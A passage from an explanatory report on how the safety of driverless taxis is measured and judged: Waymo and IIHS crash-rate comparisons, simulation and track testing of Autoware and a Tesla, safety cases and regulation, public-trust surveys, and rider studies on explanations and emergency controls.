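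The formula also assumes that F never changes, but companies keep updating their software and moving into new cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), a paper on pricing insurance for these cars, treats each software release as a sudden change in risk. If a fleet had driven 270 million miles without a death, divided equally among ten software versions, the newest version would have only 27 million. Those miles alone would show only that its death rate was below about 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate.

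In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher argues that Kalra and Paddock's approach is too strict because it ignores everything except the newest miles. Engineers usually know a good deal about a car before it leaves the test track. The researcher considers it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence that earlier precautions already justify. The quality of the earlier evidence is therefore very important.

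### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. On its figures to June 2026, human drivers would have been in about 1,024 crashes that injured someone, and its taxis were in about 183, or 82 per cent fewer. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the figures are about 58 and 3, or 95 per cent fewer. The counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

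| Type of crash causing injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles moving sideways, such as when changing lanes | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

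Almost half of Waymo's crashes are rear-end crashes. A taxi can avoid hitting the car in front, but it has much less influence over whether the driver behind hits it.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for Waymo at 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. Junction crashes showed the largest reduction then too. The pattern has held while the mileage has grown almost fivefold, but the newer totals include the earlier miles, so they do not confirm it independently.

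Insurance claims are another measure of safety. A study by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re found that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to nine claims for damage to other people's property and two for injuries. These rates were 88 and 92 per cent below those of human drivers in the same areas. The two injury claims are enough to support a comparison, because a 92 per cent reduction implies that human drivers would have had about 25, while two claims, even allowing for chance, are compatible with a true rate of at most about seven over that distance.

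### Building a fair human benchmark

Estimating the crash rate for human drivers requires more judgement than estimating the rate for the taxis. Waymo starts with police records of crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out motorways, because the comparison covers only ordinary streets.

It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A taxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of them. Comparing its one crash in 100 miles with the humans' one in 200 would make it look twice as dangerous.

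Another correction accounts for unreported crashes. American drivers fail to report an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, while taxi companies must report even minor ones to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo therefore divides the human injury rate by 0.68. It does not correct the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so human drivers probably look slightly safer on those measures than they are.

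Finally, Waymo gives more weight to the human crash rates of the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. Busy city centres have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs, so the weighting usually raises the benchmark. Waymo does not adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

The benchmark also includes old cars without modern safety features, so some of Waymo's advantage could come from driving newer vehicles. The insurance study therefore also compared the taxis with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86 per cent fewer property claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

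### An outside check

Waymo's researchers, or partners working with them, produced all of these results. The company publishes its data for others to reanalyse, and journals have reviewed the main methods, but Waymo has an obvious interest in finding that its taxis are safe.

The best outside check so far is *Rise of the machines* (2026), by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They took the crash reports that operators of driverless cars had sent to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024, removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, and read the remaining 736. They judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported only 22 per cent of these crashes to the police if the car had not been covered in expensive sensors.

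That left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles of driverless Waymo travel, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent). Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often. They were also hit from behind 40 per cent less often, but that difference could be due to chance. Only three crashes involved cyclists, too few to show any improvement.

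No one died in the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied. Human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on comparable roads. At that rate, a fleet would be involved in an average of about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, and would have a one-in-three chance of having none.

The two sets of results conflict for San Francisco. Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes there, 90 per cent, while Teoh and colleagues found only 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes, a much smaller reduction than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for what counts as reportable may explain the weak result. But the human benchmarks also differ greatly.

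| Human injury crashes per million miles | Phoenix | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues' benchmark | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| The same, divided by 0.68 for unreported crashes | 1.96 | 1.87 |
| Waymo's benchmark | 1.95 | 6.71 |

The correction for unreported crashes accounts for the whole gap between the two benchmarks in Phoenix, but only a small part of it in San Francisco. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues used the wider urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its taxis drive. Waymo's weighting is sensible, but it greatly affects the comparison. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is 90 per cent below its own benchmark but only about 64 per cent below the corrected benchmark for the wider area.

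### What critics dispute

Even the IIHS study relied on Waymo's own mileage figures, because Teoh and colleagues had no other source. A modest error in them would matter little, since Waymo would have to have reported more than three times as many miles as it drove to erase a 68 per cent reduction. The larger problem is that other companies publish little or no mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says this makes it impossible to know how often their vehicles crash, and calls for better federal data.

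Waymo's record is weak evidence of how safe its competitors are. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers and found that Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. Cruise has since stopped operating. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations about the setting, because Waymo's taxis drive on city roads that the company has mapped in advance.

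Comparisons with the average human driver include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, and Streetsblog USA considers that standard far too low. Teoh and colleagues agree that crashing less often than people does not by itself make a fleet safe. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate, though it uses a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver in some of its simulations.

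Injury figures for driverless taxis and human-driven cars are hard to compare because the taxis are often empty. A human-driven car always contains at least one person who can be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison had nobody inside. Of those 31 crashes, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 involving occupied cars. Avoiding injuries because a car is empty is a real benefit to the public, but it is not evidence of better driving. Waymo responds by citing its figures for airbag deployments, which are also down 82 per cent. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is sitting behind them.

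### Which crashes driverless cars have

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) works around the missing mileage by comparing how likely each type of crash is once a crash has happened. The comparison can therefore include every company that reports crashes, but it cannot show who crashes more often. For example, a fleet with half as many crashes of every type as human drivers would have the same mix of crash types.

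Jang used a language model to sort the companies' written accounts into the categories used in a national sample of police-reported crashes. The comparison covered 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, including 576 with no driver on board. Two types of crash made up a smaller share of the total for driverless cars than for human drivers, regardless of how serious a crash had to be for Jang to count it. The share of crashes in which one car turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share for human drivers, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times.

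Both results are consistent with Waymo's finding that junction crashes and single-vehicle crashes fall by more than crashes overall. The result for turning crashes is less certain than the other because the federal data do not record these crashes separately, so they cannot be used to check the language model.

For rear-end crashes, Jang divided the number of times cars struck the vehicle ahead by the number of times they were struck from behind. Among human drivers this ratio is 1, since every such crash has one striking car and one struck car. In the more serious crashes, the ratio for driverless cars was 0.12, meaning they struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck. Abrupt braking could lower the ratio by causing a car to be struck more often, but Jang found no sign of this in the data.

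The study also measured how much empty cars distort comparisons of crash severity. Someone was hurt in 66 per cent of crashes involving human-driven cars, 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars, and 44 per cent of those involving driverless cars with a passenger on board. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference between human-driven and driverless cars.

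Another check examined the effect of companies writing their own crash reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. The language model, working from the companies' descriptions, identified only seven of these. It was instructed to use only the geometry of the contact, but its answers followed the companies' accounts. Human readers could make the same mistake, which is a good reason to require standard fields for damage and movement.

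### A driving test with 14 skills

Crash records become informative only after the public has shared the road with the cars. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), by a University of Michigan team, proposes a two-stage test that an outside body could run before then, without access to a car's software. The first stage resembles a driving licence test, and the team called it that in an earlier version (2025). The second puts the car into simulated traffic and estimates how often it would crash.

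The licence-style stage checks 14 skills, such as following another car, turning left across traffic and stopping for a pedestrian. For each skill, the testers generate cases of varying difficulty from recordings of real traffic. To test how a car responds when another vehicle cuts in, for example, they extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public data set and graded possible cases by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision. A case is high-risk if fewer than 1 per cent of human drivers in the recordings braked that hard. The testers leave out cases that no human driver could have handled. The car attempts each case three times and fails the skill if it collides even once.

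Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tried the test on Autoware, a free driving program that many researchers use. Autoware passed six of the 14 skills in simulation.

| Skill | Cases | Attempts ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
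| Responding to an oncoming vehicle that drifts into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Responding to a vehicle turning left | 99 | 56% |
| Responding to a vehicle entering a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32% |
| Entering a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Responding to a vehicle turning right | 72 | 3% |
| Turning left across traffic | 91 | 3% |
| Six others, including traffic lights and pedestrians at a crosswalk | 286 | 0% |

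A pass or fail result doesn't show how often a system fails or how it passes. Autoware failed at turning left because of a few difficult cases, but it hit most of the pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk. Some of its passes came from extreme caution. After a pedestrian had cleared a crosswalk, it usually waited several seconds before moving, which is safe but would annoy the drivers behind.

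### Making rare dangers common

A list of skills covers only situations that somebody thought of, and it cannot give a crash rate, because the testers choose how many hard cases to include. The second stage deals with both problems by having the car drive laps of a simulated town where the other drivers behave like real ones, including their occasional mistakes. These mistakes are so rare that the car could drive for a very long time without meeting one. The testers therefore make the dangerous ones much more common and correct the results for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling.

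To illustrate the correction, suppose another driver runs a red light at one junction in 10,000, and the car under test crashes in a tenth of those cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is then one per 100,000 junctions, so observing 50 crashes would take about 5 million simulated junctions.

Now suppose the testers make another driver run the light at half of all junctions. In 1,000 junctions, the car meets 500 such drivers and crashes about 50 times. Because these drivers are 5,000 times as common in the simulation as on the road, the testers weight each crash by the real probability divided by the simulated one, 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. Fifty crashes with that weight add up to 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 junctions gives 0.00001, or one in 100,000. This estimate is as precise as the one from 5 million ordinary junctions.

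The accuracy of the estimate depends on the probabilities used to set the weights. If drivers actually run the light at one junction in 2,000, the estimate will be five times too low. A danger that the simulation leaves out, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, adds nothing to the estimate, however many laps the car drives. Like the model checkers that searched the Care-O-bot's rules, the method covers only what its designers have described.

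Liu and colleagues checked their simulated traffic against five years of crash data from Michigan. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, and real ones 3.00 times. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps, and its weighted estimate was 3,010 crashes per million miles, or one every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The simulation may count light bumps that nobody would report to the police, but under-reporting on the scale found in American crash data would explain only a small part of the gap.

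The laps also exposed faults that nobody was testing for. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular angle, Autoware planned a new route around the car and got stuck. Its developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. Autoware also sometimes stopped in the junction at a green light. The part of the program that predicts other cars' movements took no account of traffic lights, so it predicted that a car on the cross street would drive through a red light.

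Autoware's failures are weak evidence about commercial taxis, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not match systems like Waymo's. They also gave Autoware the exact positions of surrounding vehicles and people, so the test covered only its decisions and not its ability to recognise them with cameras or other sensors. A car relying on its own sensors could make the same mistakes and also fail to detect a pedestrian.

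### What the team tested on a Tesla

Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla Model 3 on the university's test track. The car ran version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver assistance software, and used its own sensors. The team tested two of the 14 skills, which were responding to a vehicle turning left across the car's path and to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Low robotic platforms carried a dummy car and a dummy child so a collision would hurt nobody. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five for each skill.

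Those two skills are among the ones Autoware failed most often, so the result is encouraging, but ten successes are weak evidence. A car that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a 6 per cent chance of passing ten randomly chosen cases. The team ran the tests at about 20 miles per hour and did not test the other 12 skills or put the Tesla through the simulated traffic, so the study provides no estimate of its crash rate. The researchers presented the trial as a demonstration that outsiders can test a commercial car without the manufacturer's help.

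### Safety cases and who judges them

No single method can show in advance that a driverless taxi is safe enough, so companies combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Waymo describes its own as a formal explanation of how it decides that its system is ready for public roads without a human driver. The overall claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. To support it, Waymo sets a separate criterion for each hazard and checks the evidence against it before releasing new software.

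One branch of such an argument might be that the taxi yields to pedestrians at night. This would depend on narrower claims that the sensors detect people in the dark, that the software predicts where they will walk and that the brakes respond in time. Track tests, simulations and road data would support each claim. An assessor would look for the claim with the weakest support. If every test pedestrian wore light clothing, for example, the tests would not show that the sensors detect people in dark clothing, and more braking data would not make up for that.

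Crash statistics then check the safety case. If it included a prediction of few collisions with cyclists and the taxis have many, part of its reasoning was wrong. Waymo's low crash rates are good evidence that its process has worked so far, but they do not show whether its criteria were strict enough, because the company itself decides what risk is unreasonable. Whether the criteria are strict enough depends on who else has to agree to them.

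Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a vehicle before it may drive itself on the road. The Act requires safety principles that aim for such vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than the average used in the Waymo comparisons, which includes drunk and careless drivers, but harder to measure, for the reason Waymo gives. The Act became law in May 2024 but needs detailed regulations before the full system can operate. In 2025, the government planned to allow pilot taxi services from spring 2026 and to complete the system in the second half of 2027.

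Many other countries approve vehicles under shared United Nations rules. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep themselves in lane while a person stays ready to take over, so it does not apply to driverless taxis. Negotiators drafted a broader regulation for automated driving and scheduled a vote on it for June 2026. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring on the road. Under this approach, national authorities or the technical services they appoint judge the manufacturer's evidence.

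The United States has long relied on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles. Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, but not how well software drives. NHTSA can investigate a defect and demand a recall, but usually after the vehicles are on the road. States add their own conditions. California, for example, requires permits for driverless testing and for carrying passengers.

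NHTSA has also loosened its federal reporting rules. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, which at first included any physical contact. Since June 2025, companies have had to report minor property damage only above a threshold closer to the one for human drivers. This spares researchers hundreds of trivial reports, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. But Teoh and colleagues noted in July 2026 that no national rule yet required companies to report how many miles they drive. Without that figure, regulators and passengers cannot calculate a crash rate.

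## Driverless taxis: what riders and the public accept

Waymo's taxis have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but most Americans think a human driver is safer. In May 2026, YouGov asked 1,112 US citizens, "Which do you think is currently safer to ride in?" (*Driverless Cars*, 2026). Sixty-five per cent chose a car driven by an average person and 7 per cent a driverless car. When the choice was between a driverless car and one they drove themselves, 72 per cent chose their own driving.

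These answers look like under-trust, but the question asked about driverless cars in general and named no company. Waymo's record is a poor guide to operators that publish no mileage, so respondents had some reason to hesitate. Thirty-eight per cent also thought driverless cars had become safer over the past five years, while 22 per cent thought they had become less safe.

People who live where the taxis operate are wary too. In LABarometer, a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents conducted between February and May 2026, only 9 per cent rated driverless taxis safe or very safe from accidents. For ride-hailing with a human driver, the figure was 12 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 per cent gave private cars the same rating, so part of the fear is probably about Los Angeles traffic.

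When asked about harassment and crime, the same residents answered differently, with 23 per cent rating driverless taxis safe and 17 per cent rating services such as Uber and Lyft safe. Most of the gap came from women, 21 per cent of whom felt safe in a driverless taxi and 13 per cent with a driver. Among men the figures were 25 and 23 per cent. Crash statistics don't measure this kind of safety, which may matter more than crash risk to a woman travelling alone at night.

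### Comfort fell for taxis and rose for trains

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on a survey of about 2,000 people each summer. Respondents watched a video about the levels of automation and then answered the same questions every year. The analysis covers only licensed drivers who said they understood at least some of the video.

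Over the six years, drivers became less comfortable with the idea of a fully automated taxi, bus, rental car or personal car, but more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways. Their trust in Level 4 and 5 automation to prevent a crash fell, while their trust in Level 2, which a person must supervise, rose.

The taxi question has an important flaw because it was about Level 5 cars, which can drive themselves anywhere and which no taxi company offers. The falling figures therefore reflect attitudes to a hypothetical car, and a person could reject it and still accept a Waymo that keeps to mapped streets.

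By chance, 316 drivers answered the survey in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. Of those who first preferred Level 5, 57 per cent later chose a lower level, and 48 per cent of those who first wanted no automation later chose a higher one. Some of this movement means little, because people who start at either end of a scale can only move inwards. Adding up all the individual changes removes that problem.

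| Level the driver would be most comfortable owning | 2019 or 2020 | 2024 or 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 (little or no automation) | 20% | 22% |
| 2 (the driver supervises) | 24% | 32% |
| 3 (the driver takes over on request) | 22% | 21% |
| 4 or 5 (the car does all the driving, at Level 4 only in some conditions) | 34% | 25% |

The drift towards supervised automation is therefore real in this group, although the 316 drivers do not represent the country.

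The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety suspects that news of problems with driverless taxis has raised doubts. In a 2025 survey, 81 per cent of drivers were very or extremely concerned that a fully driverless (Level 5) car might malfunction, compared with 47 per cent for a car that steers and controls its speed under supervision (Level 2). But the survey did not ask what news people had seen. Familiarity could explain much of the pattern, since most newer American cars have Level 2 features and driverless trains have carried passengers for decades. Driving a train on a fixed track also does not require predicting whether a pedestrian will step out.

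YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* found that most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a member of staff on board. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most were uncomfortable with self-driving cars, though they tended to believe the cars would one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

However, a 2025 survey by AAA, the motoring organisation that set up the foundation, found that 13 per cent of drivers would trust a self-driving car, up from 9 per cent a year earlier. Six in ten were still afraid to ride in one. The rise is a reason not to assume that the six-year decline will continue, although a single year's increase from such a low base does not overturn that trend.

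### How the question changes the answer

Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, report that 57 per cent of adults across 29 countries were uncomfortable with being "transported in a driverless car". When Ipsos (2026) asked people in 31 countries about safety, 36 per cent expected to feel safe and 36 per cent unsafe. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the surveys differed in countries, dates and questions, and a person can think a ride safe without feeling at ease in it.

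American survey results are similar when the same answer options are counted. Bishop's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which only 7 per cent would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one. Batur and Pendyala's *America Meets the Self-Driving Car* gives a figure of 25 per cent, but this includes people who were "somewhat" comfortable. Adding Pew's "somewhat comfortable" group raises its figure to 23 per cent.

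| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bautista and colleagues | About 42,000 adults in 29 countries, late 2022 to early 2026 | Comfort being transported in a driverless car, from 0 to 10 | 57% chose 0 to 3 |
| Bishop | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Comfort riding in a driverless car | 23% at least somewhat comfortable, 71% not too or not at all |
| Batur and Pendyala | 8,567 US adults, February and March 2026 | Comfort riding alone in a self-driving car | 25% somewhat or very comfortable |
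| YouGov | 1,112 US citizens, May 2026 | Allowing driverless taxis in their own city or town | 31% support, 51% oppose |

Roughly a quarter of Americans would be comfortable as passengers in a self-driving vehicle, and trust varies with the errand. J.D. Power, a consumer research company, found that 54 per cent of consumers had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, but only 31 per cent to transport children.

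Jervis (2026) reports in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* that the British are the most uncomfortable about riding in a driverless car, but national reputations are easy to exaggerate. Bautista and colleagues calculate that differences between countries account for only 5 to 7 per cent of the variation in attitudes to the uses of AI they studied, with the rest coming from disagreement among people in the same country.

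Surveys may also underestimate how many people will eventually ride in driverless taxis. When YouGov asked people to choose between a driverless taxi and one with a human driver at the same price and convenience, 78 per cent of Americans and 85 per cent of Britons preferred the human driver. In practice the prices differ, and one passenger in the Chinese city of Wuhan paid seven or eight yuan for a driverless trip that she thought would have cost around 30 with a driver.

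Waymo's image is a bad predictor of its ridership. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of the company worsened in 2026 while more of them considered using it. The two measures may reflect different people, since anyone can form an impression from the news but the service is only practical for people in cities where it runs. A person may also dislike the company and still want a ride.

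### Whether riding changes minds

In the Pew survey, 40 per cent of people who had taken a driverless taxi said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in a driverless car, compared with 5 per cent of those who hadn't. Riding may have reassured them, or they may have ridden because they were already comfortable.

If riding changes nobody's mind, self-selection must explain the whole gap in comfort between riders and non-riders. Of every 100 American adults, about five have taken a ride, and two of those are very comfortable. About 93 have not, and roughly five of those are very comfortable. Self-selection would therefore have to be strong enough that about 30 per cent of very comfortable people have taken a ride, compared with about 3 per cent of everyone else, a ninefold difference.

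Batur and Pendyala found that 12.8 per cent of adults aged 25 to 44 had ridden in a self-driving car, compared with 1.1 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Men were more than twice as likely as women to have ridden in one, and people in the highest-income households were nearly four times as likely as those in the lowest. Driverless taxis run in only a few cities, mostly in the West.

Riders also used ride-hailing more often than other customers. YipitData (2026), which analyses emailed receipts, compared 268 Waymo users with 9,493 Uber customers in the same cities who had never used Waymo. In the first half of 2025, the Waymo users averaged 22.8 ride-hailing trips and the others 12.9. Self-selection could therefore explain most of the gap in comfort, though riding may also have an effect.

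A fair test would offer free rides to randomly chosen people and question them before and afterwards, along with a similar group who got no ride. The researchers would have to include those who refused in the analysis, or they would be studying only willing riders. The AAA Foundation's data on 316 repeat respondents cannot substitute for this test, because several years passed between their answers and the analysis did not separate those who had ridden from those who had not.

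Personal accounts suggest that riders' nervousness fades. A public affairs director at AAA said his first trip was exciting, but by the end it felt like any other time as a passenger. He had also learned beforehand how the car's sensors worked, which may partly explain why he felt at ease.

### What riders say builds trust

For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people who had used driverless taxis in Chinese cities and took 22 rides themselves. The interviewees were between 19 and 29 years old and had all chosen to try the service, so their answers are better evidence of why riders return than of why other people avoid it.

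Repeated uneventful rides were the most obvious source of trust. A man with more than 100 rides had at first worried that the car might run out of power or lose its signal, and he relaxed when neither happened. Others assumed that a government would not license a dangerous taxi, and they liked that the service had expanded gradually from small areas with safety staff on board. One woman was fairly trusting from the start simply because she had heard of no bad incidents.

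This kind of trust depends on other people having done their checks. It is reasonable for a passenger who can't test the car, but it could collapse quickly after a scandal.

Riders also drew conclusions about safety from what they could see. One rider saw roadworks ahead on the car's map and was reassured that the car had detected them. Another considered the car strict, and therefore safe, because it would not start until she fastened her seat belt. On one of the researchers' own rides, however, the taxi set off before the passenger had buckled up. A visible precaution is a good sign only if it works every time, and even a reliable seat-belt check is weak evidence of how well the car handles a junction.

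People disagreed about the taxis' cautious driving. Some felt safer because the taxis did not speed or rush through yellow lights. Others complained that they braked hard whenever somebody cut in, and one described two driverless taxis that met at a turn and blocked each other for ten or twenty minutes. When companies suspended service in extreme weather, one rider took it as a sign that they avoided difficult conditions instead of learning to handle them. By the standard of calibrated trust, he drew the wrong conclusion, because a taxi that stays off the road in conditions it can't handle deserves more trust on the days it runs.

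Several passengers enjoyed having no driver because they could open a window or talk freely without having to please anybody. Cameras recorded them, but most were indifferent to this and worried more about the recordings leaking. One wrongly believed that the camera was only for calls and recorded nothing, so some of this acceptance rests on a misunderstanding.

### Passengers who cannot see the road

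Blind people have more to gain than most from a driverless car, but a screen showing what the car detects is less useful to them. In *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025) took 16 blind and low-vision Australians on a 50-minute drive in a people carrier. A human driver followed a fixed route in silence to imitate an automated vehicle, and the passengers discussed what they would want from one.

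Visually impaired participants began with more trust than sighted people usually do. Several called it "blind faith", explaining that they already trusted taxi drivers, support workers and strangers with their safety every day. One said that if he could not see the driver, the car "might as well be driverless". But this trust was fragile. Passengers blame a bad ride with a human driver on that driver, but Ma and colleagues point out that they may blame an unexplained swerve on driverless cars as a whole.

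They worried mostly about the start and end of the trip. A silent parked car is hard to find, and a couple of honks end before a person can follow the sound. A door that opens by itself is convenient for sighted riders, but a blind passenger could walk into it. Participants also wanted to know exactly where the car had stopped, such as across a driveway or beside the path to the front door.

Participants wanted information during the ride when they asked for it, such as an explanation after sudden braking. They thought constant commentary on things they could not see or act on would be stressful, and two said it would feel like mockery. When they spoke of control, they mostly meant being consulted about a detour or delay, though a few longed to sit in the driver's seat.

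The participants had volunteered for a study of automated vehicles, and they rode with a careful human driver. Their initial trust was high, but it might fall if they rode in a real driverless taxi that braked like the ones in Wuhan.

### What a car should explain, and when

Sighted riders also wanted an explanation when something odd happened. Some taxis in Deng and He's study gave explanations, but one passenger complained that she always heard the same sentence about traffic being "a bit complex". A useful message would give the cause, such as an accident ahead, and estimate the delay.

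Experiments on this subject began with cars that still had a driver. In *Why did my car just do that?* (2015), Koo and colleagues put 64 people in a driving simulator that sometimes braked by itself. Some drivers heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both and some heard neither. Drivers preferred hearing the reason alone. Those who heard only the action drove poorly, while those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings.

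In *Look who's talking now* (2019), Du and colleagues varied when a simulated car explained its actions. Thirty-two people each experienced a car that gave no explanation, explained before it acted, explained afterwards, or explained and let them approve or reject the action. People trusted the car more and had a stronger preference for it when it explained before acting. Their anxiety and mental workload did not differ between the conditions.

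Neither result applies directly to a taxi. Koo's drivers could use the warning to drive better, but a passenger cannot act on it. Du's finding supports advance notice, but riders most want explanations for emergency stops, and a car that has to brake at once has no time to warn them first. It can announce a planned detour beforehand and explain a sudden stop afterwards.

Tanevska, Ratheesh Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, instead varied how much information the car displayed. They showed 206 licensed drivers pictures of two journeys, each in three scenes. In the motorway journey, another car cut in dangerously. In the suburban journey, the autonomous car slowed to 20 km/h for no visible reason, and then a school appeared from behind the trees. Half the participants saw a sparse display like a satellite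 navigation screen, and the other half saw everything the car was processing and what it planned to do next.

After each scene, participants chose what to do, from letting the car carry on to taking over the driving. The researchers modelled these choices as a Markov chain, in which the chance of each choice depends only on the previous one. For example, someone who was leaving the driving to the car might have a 70 per cent chance of still doing so in the next scene. These chances differed significantly with the amount of information, the journey and participants' demographics.

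That is a reason not to show everyone the same level of detail. It does not show that the fuller display is better, because a driver who takes over more often may be appropriately alert or needlessly nervous. The participants were also looking at pictures, so they felt no braking and faced no real risk.

Researchers who test explanations in driverless taxis should be careful about treating passengers' sense of safety as a measure of success. Deng and He cite an experiment in which detailed text kept that sense of safety steady during incidents. This is welcome after a harmless stop, but after a dangerous mistake a reassuring message could lead passengers to stay in a car they should leave.

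### Stopping a taxi that has no driver

In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 74 per cent of Americans wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong. Driverless taxis do not allow this. Many still have a steering wheel, but the operators forbid passengers to touch it, and a passenger may be drunk, asleep or unable to drive. Passengers can only end the trip or call for help.

| What the passenger can do | What should happen | What can go wrong |
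|---|---|---|
| Ask the car to pull over | It looks for a safe place and stops there | It may take a while, or stop somewhere awkward |
| Call support | An employee talks to the passenger and may arrange a stop | The call needs a network connection and a free employee |
| Press an emergency button | It summons help without a search through menus | The passenger may not know that it exists |
| Use the emergency door release | The door opens | The passenger may step into traffic |

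In Deng and He's study, the first author's taxi began to drive abnormally slowly. She panicked and wanted to get out, but could see no emergency button. Eventually she found a telephone icon on the screen and reached customer service, who put a remote safety driver in control to stop the car. Nobody explained what had gone wrong, then or later.

The researchers then inspected the safety equipment in other taxis. Some of it would pass a checklist but would be hard for a frightened passenger to use. One company's cars had an SOS button above the front passenger seat, away from the main display, with no explanation in the car. In another case, the instructions in the safety video were to press a button to release the door, but those on the door were to pull the handle twice. Emergency hammers came without clear instructions.

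Riders suggested cheap improvements, such as explaining the controls in the app while people wait for the car. One wanted a physical button that would work without a network. A button that only places a call is useless when the connection fails. A better design would let the car start a safe stop by itself and contact a person at the same time.

Passengers also wanted smaller kinds of control. They could not ask the car to wait while they bought a bottle of water, or to stop a little further on. One man chose a drop-off point in the app, which did not show the 200 metres of guard rail there, and he had to walk along the road beside passing cars. Pony.ai, a Chinese operator, lets passengers drag the stopping point forwards or backwards on a map at pick-up, but the researchers could not tell how far a movement on the screen would shift the car.

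Giving riders more control also gives them more responsibility, which some do not want. One rider preferred not to be able to set the speed because she thought she would be to blame if she chose a faster one and the car crashed. Another wanted to tell the car to hurry. A company could satisfy both by letting riders make choices about comfort, route and stopping place, while keeping control of anything that affects the risk of a crash.

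Remote staff do different jobs at different companies. Waymo says that its employees respond to a car's requests for information and can suggest a path, but that the car continues to drive itself. The remote safety driver in the Chinese taxi took direct control, which amounts to a handover to somebody outside the vehicle.

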